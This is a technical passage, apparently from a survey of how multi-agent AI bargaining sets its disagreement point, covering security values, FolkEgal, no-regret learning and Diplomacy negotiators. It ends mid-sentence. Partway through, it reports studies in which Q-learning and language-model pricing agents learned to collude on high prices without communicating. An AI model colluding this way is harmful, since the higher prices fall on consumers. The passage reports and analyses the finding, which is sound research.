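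The gap can be large even in a symmetric game. In Hargreaves Heap and Seven's model of an arms race, two players each divide an endowment R between weapons and production, and each receives a share of total production equal to its share of the weapons. The security value, which is the most a player can get if the other spends everything on weapons, is about 0.17R. If both players choose the level of arms that guarantees this value, however, each gets about 0.59R, more than the 0.50R they get in equilibrium. Using the security value as d would therefore put the baseline far below what even two very cautious players would earn.

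### Three or more agents

With three or more agents, the minimax value can be higher than the security value if the opponents must randomise independently. Suppose a player hides in one of two rooms and two searchers each choose a room. The player gets 0 if both searchers choose its room and 1 otherwise. Its security value is 1/2. Hiding in each room half the time guarantees this much, because the searchers can do no better than choose the same room, and no other policy guarantees more.

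To hold the player to 1/2, the searchers must always search the same room and keep the player from knowing which one. They can do this by choosing the room with a shared coin toss that only they can see. If each instead tosses its own coin, both enter any given room only a quarter of the time, so the player gets 3/4. No other pair of independent policies does better for the searchers. The minimax value is therefore 1/2 with a shared secret coin and 3/4 without one, while the security value is 1/2 in both cases.

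The security value doesn't depend on whether opponents can coordinate in secret, because the worst response to a known policy can always be a single joint action. Secret coordination affects only what the opponents can enforce. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, pessimistically assume that opponents can coordinate this way. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, make the same assumption, which lets them treat all the opponents as one agent and solve a linear program. Crandall and Goodrich add that without secret communication, computing the opponents' minimax policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist for large games.

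Principals who define the disagreement point as a guarantee should use the maximin value, which is the lower of the two. If they define it as the harshest punishment the other agents can carry out, they should use the minimax value, which requires specifying what the punishers can coordinate on.

### Neural networks and adversarial training

Whether maximin equals minimax also depends on which policies the agents can use. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. With deterministic policies, player 1 can guarantee only 0, so the maximin value is 0. The minimax value is 1, because player 1 can match whatever player 2 shows if player 1 gets to respond. If both players can randomise, both values are 1/2.

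Von Neumann's theorem requires that a player can mix any two policies and that the mixture's payoff is the weighted average of theirs. A neural network can output probabilities, but averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their behaviour, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent that average behaviour. An agent could still mix policies by drawing one of several networks at random before each round. If each agent must deploy a single network, the security value may be lower than the minimax value.

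Even when the values are equal, they can be hard to compute. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) considers players that control the parameters of neural networks instead of choosing action probabilities directly. Even if the underlying game is a simple zero-sum one, the payoff is no longer a well-behaved function of what the players control, and the usual guarantees of efficient computation "collapse". The problem can be hard even without a large network. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that min-max optimisation in general is hard for CLS, a class of search problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm, even in two dimensions and with separate constraints on the two players' choices.

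Designers can estimate a security value by adversarial training. They train agent i to maximise its reward and an adversary to minimise that reward, much as Clifton and Riché trained their punishment policies.

Two calculations show how close such a pair of policies is to the true value. Fixing agent i's policy and finding the worst response gives a lower bound on the security value. Fixing the adversary's policy and finding agent i's best response gives an upper bound. The difference between the bounds is the duality gap. In Harsanyi's game, suppose player 1 always plays the second row and its adversary plays each column half the time. The lower bound is 1, the upper bound is 1.5 and the gap is 0.5. If player 1 switches to its defensive mix, the lower bound rises to 1.5 and the gap falls to zero. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) proves that the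 gap is zero exactly when the two policies are an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, and that with a gap of δ neither player can gain more than δ by switching policies.

*Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) shows that when two learning algorithms repeatedly play a game with the right convexity properties, the gap for their average policies after T rounds is at most the sum of their regrets divided by T. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap shrinks to zero, and the payoff each average policy guarantees approaches that player's security value.

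Both calculations are less reliable with neural networks because each requires an exact best response, which designers can only search for with another training run. If the search misses the worst response, the supposed lower bound may be too high. An undertrained agent pushes the estimate down, so it is unclear whether the final estimate is too high or too low. In the example game, if the adversary never discovered H, designers would estimate player 2's security value at 5 instead of 1, and the Nash agreement would be (7, 6.5) instead of (11, 4.5). H is easy to find in a three-row table, but in a large environment the most harmful behaviour might be a long sequence of actions that no adversary happens to try. Player 1's principal would then have good reason to dispute the estimate.

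### From security values to an agreement: FolkEgal

Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005) shows how to use security values to efficiently compute a cooperative equilibrium of a repeated matrix game. The method relies on the folk theorem, under which threats of punishment can support any feasible average payoffs above the players' minimax values. Crandall and Goodrich describe this equilibrium as the one corresponding to the Nash bargaining solution.

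A stochastic game is too large for this method, since its payoff table would need a row or column for every policy. There are exponentially many policies, even counting only deterministic ones that ignore history. Munoz de Cote and Littman's FolkEgal algorithm targets the egalitarian solution without building the table.

1. **Solve two zero-sum games.** In the first, player 1 maximises its own reward and player 2 minimises it. The second reverses the roles. Together they yield the security values v1 and v2, a defensive policy for each player and an attack policy for each player.
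2. **Subtract the security values.** This moves the disagreement point to (0, 0), so payoffs now measure gains.
3. **Find the two extreme agreements.** The algorithm treats the players as a single agent and solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem twice, first to find the point R that is best for player 1 and then the point L that is best for player 2.
4. **Check the extremes.** If player 2 gains at least as much as player 1 even at R, then R is the egalitarian point. If player 1 gains at least as much as player 2 even at L, then L is.
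5. **Search between them.** Otherwise, the algorithm finds the weights on the two players' gains that give L and R the same score, and looks for a joint policy with a higher score. If it finds one, the new point replaces L or R, depending on which player gains more there, and the search continues. If not, L and R are the ends of the relevant piece of the frontier, and the algorithm alternates between them in the proportion that equalises the gains.
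6. **Add threats.** Each player switches to its attack policy if the other departs from the agreement. If the smaller gain is no larger than the permitted error, there is nothing worth agreeing on and both players use their defensive policies.

In the example game, step 2 subtracts (4, 1) from each payoff pair. The best point for player 1 is (12, 4), with gains of (8, 3), and the best for player 2 is (2, 8), with gains of (−2, 7). Weights of 2/7 on player 1's gain and 5/7 on player 2's give both points the same score, 31/7. Mutual cooperation, (6, 7), has gains of (2, 6) and scores 34/7, so it replaces (2, 8). Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give (6, 7) and (12, 4) the same score, and no outcome in the table scores higher, so the search stops. Playing (C, C) in five ninths of the rounds and (D, C) in four ninths gives both players a gain of 4.67, which is the egalitarian agreement (8.67, 5.67). The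 attack policies are H for player 1 and D for player 2.

The search is fast because the unexplored part of the frontier always lies inside a triangle, and each step at least halves the triangle's area. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Solving the zero-sum games and the single-agent problems also takes polynomial time, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

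Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small grid games. Two players move at the same time, and each earns 100 points for reaching a goal. The game ends as soon as either arrives, so both can score only by arriving together. Each step subtracts 1 point, or 10 in the asymmetric game, and standing still subtracts nothing. The table gives each player's expected payoff when both use defensive policies and when both follow FolkEgal's agreement.

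| Grid game | Defensive policies | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | 0 | 82.8 |
| **Chicken** | 43.7 | 83.6 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 46.5 | 88.8 |
| **Compromise** | 0 | 78.7 |
| **Asymmetric** | 0 | 37.2 |

The security values are zero because each player assumes its opponent is hostile. In the coordination game, the players only have to pass each other without colliding, but a hostile opponent could block the way indefinitely. Each player therefore stands still to avoid the penalty for moving. In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside, so again neither moves.

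The middle column may differ from the disagreement point, because two defensive players can earn more than their security values. In the three games where the column shows 0, the security value must also be 0, since a player can guarantee 0 by standing still and its security value can't exceed its payoff when both play defensively. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, 43.7 and 46.5 are only upper limits on the security values.

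FolkEgal's agreements often involve waiting. In chicken, both players want the central path, and the alternative runs through a wall that lets a player pass only half the time. Under the agreement, one player takes the centre, then waits beside the goal until the other catches up. They swap roles between rounds so that their average payoffs are equal. In the asymmetric game, the agreement combines an outcome with payoffs of (32.1, 42.1) and one with payoffs of (85, −10), using the second about a tenth of the time. Player 2 does worse in those rounds than if it had stood still, but individual rationality here concerns its average payoff, which at 37.2 is well above its security value.

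### Learning when the payoffs are unknown

FolkEgal needs a complete model of the game, which agents that learn during play may lack. To deal with this, researchers have used security values both as a minimum for a learner's own payoff and as the baseline for an agreement.

Powers and colleagues use the first approach in repeated games with known payoffs but unknown opponents. For two players, they require a learner to respond nearly optimally to a chosen class of opponents, reach a Pareto-optimal result against a copy of itself, and average at least its security value, minus a small error, against any opponent. Their algorithms meet the last requirement by switching to a defensive policy when other strategies fail.

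Crandall and Goodrich give their learner, M-Qubed, less information. It has access to its own payoffs and everyone's actions, but not to the other players' payoffs. It starts with optimistic estimates of each action's value, which makes it more likely to try cooperation, and it tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below its security value. The probability that it uses a cautious rule is the ratio of that loss to a fixed tolerance, raised to the tenth power. This probability is about 0.001 at half the tolerance and 0.35 at nine tenths. Once the loss reaches the tolerance, M-Qubed plays its defensive policy forever, so its total loss is bounded and its average loss per round goes to zero.

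In a test of this guarantee, M-Qubed played rock-paper-scissors, scored as 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, against an opponent that knew its action probabilities in every round. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first but recovered to an average of 0.5, its security value, after about 3,500 rounds. A version without the defensive policy never recovered. In many two-player games against copies of itself, M-Qubed approached the payoffs of the Nash bargaining solution computed with security values as d.

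A security guarantee can also make a learner easier to exploit. In one version of chicken, a player that yields gets 1 if the other dares, and both get 0 if both dare. A learner that must average at least 1 has to yield almost always to an opponent that always dares, and that opponent then gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. Powers and colleagues conclude that two learners with such guarantees cannot be in equilibrium with each other, because each would do better by always daring. Their requirement therefore conflicts with the one in Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004), that the learning algorithms themselves be in equilibrium. The security value may still be a reasonable baseline for a bargain, even where a learner does badly if others know it guarantees itself that value.

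*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, by Aristide Tossou and colleagues, takes the second approach. Rewards are random and neither player knows their averages in advance, but both observe all actions and rewards. The players have to learn the security values and the egalitarian agreement at the same time.

In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.3, which is also each player's security value. If only player 1 defects, the payoffs are (1.8, 0), and if only player 2 defects, they are (0.1, 1.8). By alternating between the last two outcomes in the right proportion, the players can each average about 0.926, which the paper gives as 23/25. Maximising the sum of the payoffs would instead select (0.1, 1.8), which gives player 1 less than its security value.

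The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the average reward of each joint action, which narrows with experience. It uses the highest plausible rewards to compute a defensive policy for each player, then estimates the player's security value by evaluating that policy against the worst response under the lowest plausible rewards. After subtracting these estimates from the rewards, it checks every pair of joint actions to find the egalitarian agreement, which never requires more than two. If the security values or the agreement are still too uncertain, the players play the joint action responsible for most of the uncertainty. Otherwise, they follow the agreement. They repeat the calculation whenever the number of times they have played some joint action doubles.

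Tossou and colleagues measure regret as the total shortfall from the egalitarian payoff over T rounds, for whichever player falls further short. They prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can do better than T^(2/3) in every game. A player that only wants its security value can achieve a regret of order √T against any opponent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after a million rounds is about 0.001 per round for the security value and 0.01 for the egalitarian payoff.

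The agreement is harder to learn because a tiny difference in rewards can change it completely. Suppose player 1 has at least three actions but earns 0.5 at every joint action, while player 2 earns 1 at one joint action and 0.5 at all others. Both security values are 0.5. Player 1 can never gain, so the agreement gives player 2 its highest payoff, and the payoffs are (0.5, 1). Now suppose that one other joint action instead pays 0.5 + ε to each player. Both players can now gain, so the egalitarian rule selects (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε), which lowers player 2's payoff by almost half a unit per round.

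The players can't find out which game they are in without risking a substantial loss. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² observations of a joint action, and player 2 loses half a unit on each observation away from (0.5, 1) if the bonus doesn't exist. If they skip the search and the bonus does exist, player 1 loses ε per round, or εT in total. The two losses are of the same order, T^(2/3), when ε is about T^(−1/3).

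The large loss comes from errors in the rewards that determine the frontier, not from errors in the security values. On a downward-sloping frontier, an error in one player's security value changes each player's egalitarian payoff by at most the size of the error. Under the Nash solution, the change can be larger than the error. By the formula for a straight frontier, an error in d2 changes player 1's Nash payoff by 1/(2b) times the error, and this factor becomes very large when player 2 gives up little for each unit that player 1 gains. Tossou and colleagues leave open whether players can learn the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement with regret that grows more slowly than T.

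## Independent learning payoffs as the disagreement point

Clifton's second candidate is the independent learning payoff, which is what each agent earns when all of them train on their own rewards without an agreement. *Towards a Pareto-optimal Solution in General-Sum Games* (Sen, Airiau and Mukherjee, 2003) describes independent learners as agents that do not model the others and in effect treat them as passive parts of a changing environment.

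This payoff depends on more than the game. Let L1 and L2 be the two learning algorithms, including their learning rates, exploration schedules and memory. Training also involves chance, which programmers control with a number known as a seed, ω. A run with seed ω produces the policies π1(ω) and π2(ω), and the independent learning payoff is the average over seeds:

d_i = E_ω[V_i(π1(ω), π2(ω))].

### Estimating the payoffs

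Principals can seldom calculate this average exactly, but they can estimate it by simulation:

1. Fix both algorithms and all their settings before looking at any results.
2. Train the pair from scratch many times, with a different seed each time.
3. Freeze the trained policies, switch off exploration and measure what each agent earns.
4. Average the payoff profiles and report how much they vary between runs.

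The first step prevents a principal from trying many settings and submitting the ones that favor its agent. The simulations should also either copy the order of moves in the real interaction or swap the roles between runs because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, the agent who moves first in a negotiation has a structural advantage that training cannot remove.

The fourth step includes the spread because an average can describe an outcome that never occurs. If an agent's payoff is 4 in half the runs and 2 in the other half, the average is 3. After 100 runs the standard error is only 0.1, so the average looks precise even though no run produced a payoff of 3. A list of the distinct outcomes and their frequencies is more informative here than an error bar.

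### The example game

In the example game, simple learners all reach the same outcome. Suppose player 2 cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds. Player 1's three actions then pay, on average,

C: 2 + 4q, D: 4 + 8q, H: 3.

D gives player 1 the highest payoff for every q between 0 and 1, so it dominates the other two actions. A learner that keeps a running average of each action's payoff will come to prefer D, whatever player 2 does. Once player 1 plays D, player 2 earns 5 from D and 4 from C. Both players settle on D, so the disagreement point is d = (4, 5).

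Player 2's learning depends on player 1's. When player 1 plays H, both of player 2's actions give it a payoff of 1, so player 2 learns nothing about which is better. It learns that D is better only from rounds where player 1 plays C or D.

Leaving exploration on would distort the estimate. If each player picks a random action in a tenth of the rounds and plays D in the rest, the average payoffs are (4.28, 4.92). Player 1 gains when player 2 cooperates by accident. Player 2 gains less from player 1's accidental cooperation than it loses from its own mistakes and from occasional harm. Using these averages as d moves the Nash agreement from (7, 6.5) to (7.22, 6.39).

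The table compares the agreements with those at the security values. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, it uses the usual ideal point, which is (10, 7.5) at d = (4, 5).

| Solution | Agreement at d = (4, 1) | Agreement at d = (4, 5) | Share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates at d = (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | (11, 4.5) | (7, 6.5) | 5/6 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | (9.33, 5.33) | (7.27, 6.36) | 0.79 |
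| **Egalitarian** | (8.67, 5.67) | (6, 7) | 1 |
| **Utilitarian** | (12, 4) | (12, 4) | 0 |

Player 1's disagreement payoff is 4 in both columns, but player 2's differs because a self-interested player 1 never uses H. Under the egalitarian solution, this difference means player 1 cooperates in all rounds instead of five ninths of them. The unrestricted utilitarian agreement now gives player 2 less than it would earn with no deal. The utilitarian rule selects (10, 5) when restricted to individually rational agreements.

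### A lower bound for no-regret learners

Player 2's independent learning payoff is above its security value here, and player 1's is equal to it. Neither could have been lower if the players used algorithms with vanishing regret. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, give the standard definition. Let x_t and y_t be the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions in round t, and let u1 be player 1's expected payoff. Player 1's external regret after T rounds is

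R_T = max over x of Σ_t [u1(x, y_t) − u1(x_t, y_t)],

its shortfall from the best fixed policy in hindsight. A learner has vanishing regret if R_T/T goes to zero however the other player behaves.

The bound follows in two steps. Let x* be player 1's defensive policy. Over T rounds it would have earned at least T·v1, whatever player 2 did. By the definition of regret, the learner's actual total is at most R_T below what x* would have earned. Therefore

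(1/T) Σ_t u1(x_t, y_t) ≥ v1 − R_T/T,

and the right-hand side approaches v1. The argument assumes nothing about player 2, and it applies to player 2 in the same way. If both learners have vanishing regret, neither coordinate of d can fall below its security value in the long run.

The bound covers average earnings over the whole run. The policies in use at the end might do worse, so principals who rely on the guarantee should measure average earnings during training instead of freezing the final policies and measuring those.

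Algorithms with this property are easy to find for payoff tables. One is multiplicative weights, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have had high payoffs. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, two such learners with at most n actions each need on the order of log(n)/ε² rounds to bring average regret down to ε, so halving the regret takes about four times as many rounds. Stochastic games are harder, and Foster, Golowich and Kakade had earlier ruled out polynomial-time no-regret algorithms for them if the comparison includes policies that depend on the history of play.

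Vanishing regret also implies that learners reach (D, D) in the example game. Player 1 earns at least 1 less in each round it plays C or H than it would have with D, so the expected number of such rounds is at most its regret. Player 2 loses 1 whenever it plays C and player 1 does not play H, so the number of rounds in which player 2 plays C is at most the sum of the two players' regrets. Both numbers go to zero as a share of all rounds.

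In other games, vanishing regret allows many outcomes, because it guarantees only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which neither player could gain by committing in advance to a single action. If the game is given as a payoff table, principals can use linear programming to find each player's highest and lowest payoffs across these equilibria. This gives them a range for the disagreement point d without any training.

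It is much harder to determine which part of that range a short run can reach. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in games with n actions per player, it is NP-hard to find a near-best equilibrium among those that no-regret learning could produce in substantially fewer than n rounds. This holds whether "best" means the highest total payoff or the highest payoff for one player. A principal's search for a short training run that gives its agent the most favourable baseline is therefore intractable in the worst case.

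### Why ordinary Q-learning lacks the guarantee

Q-learning is one of the most common reinforcement learning methods. In a game with a single state and no memory, it keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action and updates it after receiving a reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α is the learning rate. The agent usually plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Its convergence proof assumes an environment that does not change, and as Sen and colleagues note, other learners violate that assumption.

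In matching pennies, a Q-learner can fall far below its security value. Player 1 could guarantee 1/2 by randomising equally between heads and tails, but a Q-learner shows whichever side has the higher estimated value. An opponent that runs the same calculation can predict this choice and show the other side. If player 1 picks a side at random in a tenth of the rounds, it wins only when the random pick differs from its preferred side, so its average payoff is 0.05. Its regret stays large because at least one of the two fixed choices, always heads or always tails, would have won at least half the time.

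Out-of-date estimates cause smaller losses even without a hostile opponent. Suppose player 1 in the example game last tried C while player 2 was cooperating, so Q(C) is 6. Player 2 then starts defecting, and Q(D) falls to about 4. Player 1 switches to C, which now pays only 2. With α = 0.1, Q(C) takes seven rounds to drop below 4, and player 1 earns half its security value in each of those rounds.

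Two Q-learners may still do well against each other, but principals who simulate them have to check whether the resulting d is at least the security vector.

### Different outcomes from the same game

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the two-option game that Stastny and colleagues use, makes the baseline much less stable than the example game does.

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
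| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

With the security values (4/3, 2/3) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (3, 1.5), which the players can reach by tossing a shared coin between the two matching outcomes. Both (B, B) and (S, S) are equilibria, so once learners reach either one, neither has a reason to leave. Both are also on the Pareto frontier, so if the learned payoffs become the disagreement point d, the only individually rational agreement is d itself, which is (4, 1) after (B, B) and (2, 2) after (S, S). The choice of bargaining solution then no longer matters, because learning has already determined the agreement.

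The learning rates can determine which equilibrium the players reach. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose B, and suppose each learner adjusts its own probability in small steps in the direction that raises its expected payoff. The slope of player 1's expected payoff with respect to p is 6q − 2, and the slope of player 2's with respect to q is 3p − 2. If both probabilities start at one half, the slopes are 1 and −1/2, so player 1 moves towards B while player 2 moves towards S.

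If p passes 2/3 before q falls below 1/3, player 2 reverses direction and joins player 1 at B. If q falls below 1/3 first, player 1 reverses direction and joins player 2 at S. Solving the two equations shows that the players reach (B, B) if player 2's learning rate is less than twice player 1's, and (S, S) if it is more than twice. Engineers normally tune learning rates for speed, but crossing this threshold also doubles one player's payoff and halves the other's.

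Average payoffs also depend on whether the agents trained together. Suppose half of all runs end at (B, B) and half at (S, S). Agents from the same run always match, and their average payoffs are (3, 1.5), which is on the frontier. If each principal trains a pair in its own simulator and deploys only its own agent from that pair, the two deployed agents fail to match half the time, and the averages fall to (1.5, 0.75). Stastny and colleagues are concerned with separate training. Their runs also settled on different efficient outcomes, though their learners took account of each other's learning.

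Learners may also miss an equilibrium that both would prefer. Sen and colleagues tested agents slightly more sophisticated than independent learners, in that they tracked how often the opponent chose each action. One of the test games had an equilibrium worth 10 to each player and another worth 5 to each. In most runs the agents settled on the one worth 5, because its actions had higher average payoffs against an opponent that was still exploring. When the agents could announce an action before the other moved, they learned to reach the equilibrium worth 10. Principals who simulate the no-deal outcome therefore have to decide whether the agents can still communicate without a deal.

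### Cooperation without an agreement

Memory can change the baseline even in the example game. The argument for (D, D) assumes that a player's choice now has no effect on what the other player does later. If both learners can condition on the previous round, they may learn to cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after anything else. When future rewards are discounted by γ per round, a lone defection by player 1 earns 12 once and 4 in every later round, compared with 6 in every round from continued cooperation. Cooperation pays at least as much if

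6 ≥ 12(1 − γ) + 4γ,

which means γ ≥ 3/4. For player 2 the condition is only γ ≥ 1/3. Learners that are patient enough could therefore settle on (C, C) without any agreement, although they could equally well settle on (D, D). In the first case d = (6, 7), which is already on the frontier. Player 1 then gets 6, where the Nash solution from (4, 5) would have given it 7.

Simulated markets provide the best-known evidence that learners find such arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had competing Q-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly. The algorithms could condition on recent prices but not communicate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm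 to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then gradually climbed back.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models acting as sellers set prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly innocuous differences in the wording of the models' instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. With agents like these, principals must also fix the wording of the prompt before estimating d.

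If two such sellers opened formal talks with their independent learning payoffs as the disagreement point d, they would have little left to gain, because d would already include most of the benefit of cooperating. These payoffs may accurately forecast what happens without a deal, but they are the wrong baseline for principals who want d to represent each side acting alone.

Requiring vanishing external regret removes the ambiguity in the example game. A player 1 that cooperates forever with a cooperating player 2 has a regret of 6 per round, because always defecting against the same sequence of play would have earned 12. No-regret learners therefore cannot stay at (C, C), and their baseline is (4, 5) regardless of what they remember. But if principals would actually deploy patient Q-learners, the no-regret payoffs describe agents that will not be used. The requirement also does not help in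 Bach or Stravinsky, where learners have no regret at either efficient equilibrium.

### Negotiators that estimate their no-deal values

The most elaborate use of learned no-deal payoffs is in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and all move at once. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents trained to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers froze the agents' networks and added a procedure for negotiating contracts about the next turn.

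To estimate what players i and j would get without a contract, the procedure samples many moves for each from the trained policies and keeps the one that looks best for that player. It combines these two moves with sampled moves for the other five players, and a trained value network estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. The averages of these estimates are the initial no-deal values. The procedure then scores each candidate contract by the product of the two players' gains over these values, counting any loss as zero.

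The no-deal values also help determine which contracts the procedure considers. Each turn has between 10^21 and 10^64 legal joint actions, too many to check every contract, so the procedure shortlists moves that score well on a weighted sum of the two players' winning chances. The weight on the partner's chances includes the ratio of the two no-deal values, which puts a strong and a weak player on a comparable scale.

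Kramár and colleagues noted that this baseline can understate a player's fallback, because a player that fails to agree with one partner may do better by signing with another than by playing alone. Their procedure therefore simulates the other negotiations. It finds the highest-scoring contract for every pair, raises each player's no-deal value to reflect its best alternative partner, and repeats these steps, changing the values gradually so that the simulated partnerships do not oscillate.

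Suppose, as an invented example, that without a contract player i wins with probability 0.20 and player j with probability 0.10. One contract would raise these probabilities to 0.24 and 0.14, so the product of the two players' gains is 0.0016. Another would raise them to 0.22 and 0.17, for a product of 0.0014. The first contract is chosen because its product is larger. If j could get 0.13 by signing with a third player, j's gains would be measured from 0.13 instead of 0.10. The products would then be 0.0004 and 0.0008, and the second contract would be chosen.

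Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. With contracts that specified both players' moves, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With a simpler protocol that offered only peace treaties and did not use the Nash product, the advantage was at most 56 per cent. Contracts were binding in these tests. The negotiators gained from making deals, but the tests did not compare the no-contract baseline with alternatives such as the security values. The value network was trained on games without communication, so its forecasts of play without a contract probably leave out deals in later turns.

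*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, uses the Nash product differently. Its training method builds a library of policies by repeatedly training a new best response to a mixture of the old ones. Some versions use the Nash product to choose the mixture, and some use it to score outcomes when the agent searches ahead. In Colored Trails, five of the six solvers whose results came closest to the Pareto frontier were based on the Nash solution. In Deal or No Deal, the agents labelled Fair and Coop used the Nash product in their search.

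The rules of Deal or No Deal set the payoff for a failed negotiation at 0, so the researchers did not have to estimate it. The independent reinforcement learner, which trained by playing against itself, earned 4.85 points against a copy of itself. Since the game awards points only for deals, 4.85 is the payoff when both sides negotiate selfishly, rather than the payoff when a negotiation fails.

The table below applies both baselines to the games against people. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 4.85 is also the right baseline for the human.

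| Agent | Human's points | Agent's points | Nash product at d = (0, 0) | Nash product at d = (4.85, 4.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 | 2.87 |
| **Coop** | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 | 2.46 |
| **Independent learner** | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 | 1.67 |
| **Competitive 2** | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 | 0.79 |
| **Competitive 1** | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 | 0.19 |

The ranking stays the same, but the best product goes from 1.6 times the worst at the first baseline to about 15 times the worst at the second. The figure of 4.85 is a weak estimate of d, because Li and colleagues tuned several independent learners and kept the one with the best results. To estimate d for bargaining, one would fix the settings first and average over seeds.

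*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2026) presents an optimiser that automates competition followed by bargaining. To train a single neural network on several error measures, it divides the network's parameters into blocks, and each block first minimises its own error until the gradients are nearly zero. The errors at that point become the disagreement point, and a second phase maximises the product of the improvements over it. The method outperformed three established optimisers on a test problem from fluid dynamics.

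This is only an analogy to bargaining, because the blocks have no principals, but two of its difficulties carry over. Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that nearly zero gradients do not prove that the first phase has reached a stable equilibrium. Raw gains can also turn negative during training, so the method replaces each one with a smooth function of it that is always positive. At their setting, a gain of zero counts as about 0.14 and a gain of 0.1 as about 0.19. The optimiser can therefore accept a result that is worse than d on one measure, which a principal with a veto would reject.

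### Choosing a learner to move the baseline

Using the independent learning payoffs as d gives each principal a reason to submit a learner that will do well relative to the other principal's. Li and colleagues' games between agents give a sense of the possible effect. The table shows the average points when each side uses either Coop or the independent learner. Coop does not train only on its own reward, so not all of these averages are independent learning payoffs.

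| | Player 2 uses Coop | Player 2 uses the independent learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses Coop** | 6.67, 6.67 | 5.63, 7.05 |
| **Player 1 uses the independent learner** | 7.05, 5.63 | 4.85, 4.85 |

If the players receive these payoffs, the tougher agent is risky, since it gains 0.38 against Coop but loses 0.78 against another tough agent. If the payoffs are only a baseline for a later bargain, the risk disappears. On a frontier that trades points one for one, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both give player 1 an equal split plus half of d1 − d2. The independent learner then raises player 1's share by 0.71 whichever agent player 2 submits. The players never receive the low score of 4.85, because they reach an agreement.

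Principals can limit this by agreeing on the algorithms before either of them trains, but they then need one agreement before they can negotiate another. The learning rates in Bach or Stravinsky show that the agreement on algorithms must also cover their settings.

A principal could also change the reward. Suppose player 1 in the example game trains on its own payoff minus player 2's. H then scores higher than D whenever player 2 cooperates in less than a third of the rounds, so the learner has an incentive to do harm that is absent under its true payoffs. The result is no longer an independent learning payoff, because player 1's principal has chosen the no-deal behaviour for its effect on player 2.

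## Chosen threats as the disagreement point

A player makes a threat when it chooses what it will do without a deal for the effect on the other player. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to players who do this. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, quoted in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), later distinguished bargaining with fixed threats from bargaining with variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what happens without a deal, as with the buyer and the seller of the machine. They are variable if each player can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit itself to one.

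### Nash's two stages

In Nash's model, the players choose threats in the first stage and bargain in the second.

1. **Threats.** Each player chooses a policy, which may be random, and commits to using it if there is no deal.
2. **Disagreement point.** The payoffs that the two threats would produce become d.
3. **Demands.** Both players know d, and each states the payoff it wants.
4. **Outcome.** If the demands are jointly feasible, each player gets what it demanded. If not, both must carry out their threats.

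The demand stage has too many equilibria, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues explain in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). Any pair of demands on the Pareto frontier that gives both players more than d is an equilibrium, because a player who asks for more makes the demands incompatible and a player who asks for less gets less. Nash resolved this by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. The probability that demands are compatible is 1 inside the feasible set and falls quickly towards zero outside it. As the uncertainty shrinks, only the demands that maximise the product of the gains over d remain an equilibrium, so the second stage ends at the Nash solution.

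Players who can predict the deal from d will choose their threats to get a better deal. Every deal is on the frontier, so a threat that improves the deal for one player makes it worse for the other. The threat stage is therefore strictly competitive. Like a zero-sum game, it has optimal policies and a single pair of payoffs, even if the underlying game has many equilibria.

### Threats in the example game

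On the long segment of the example game's frontier, the Nash solution gives player 1

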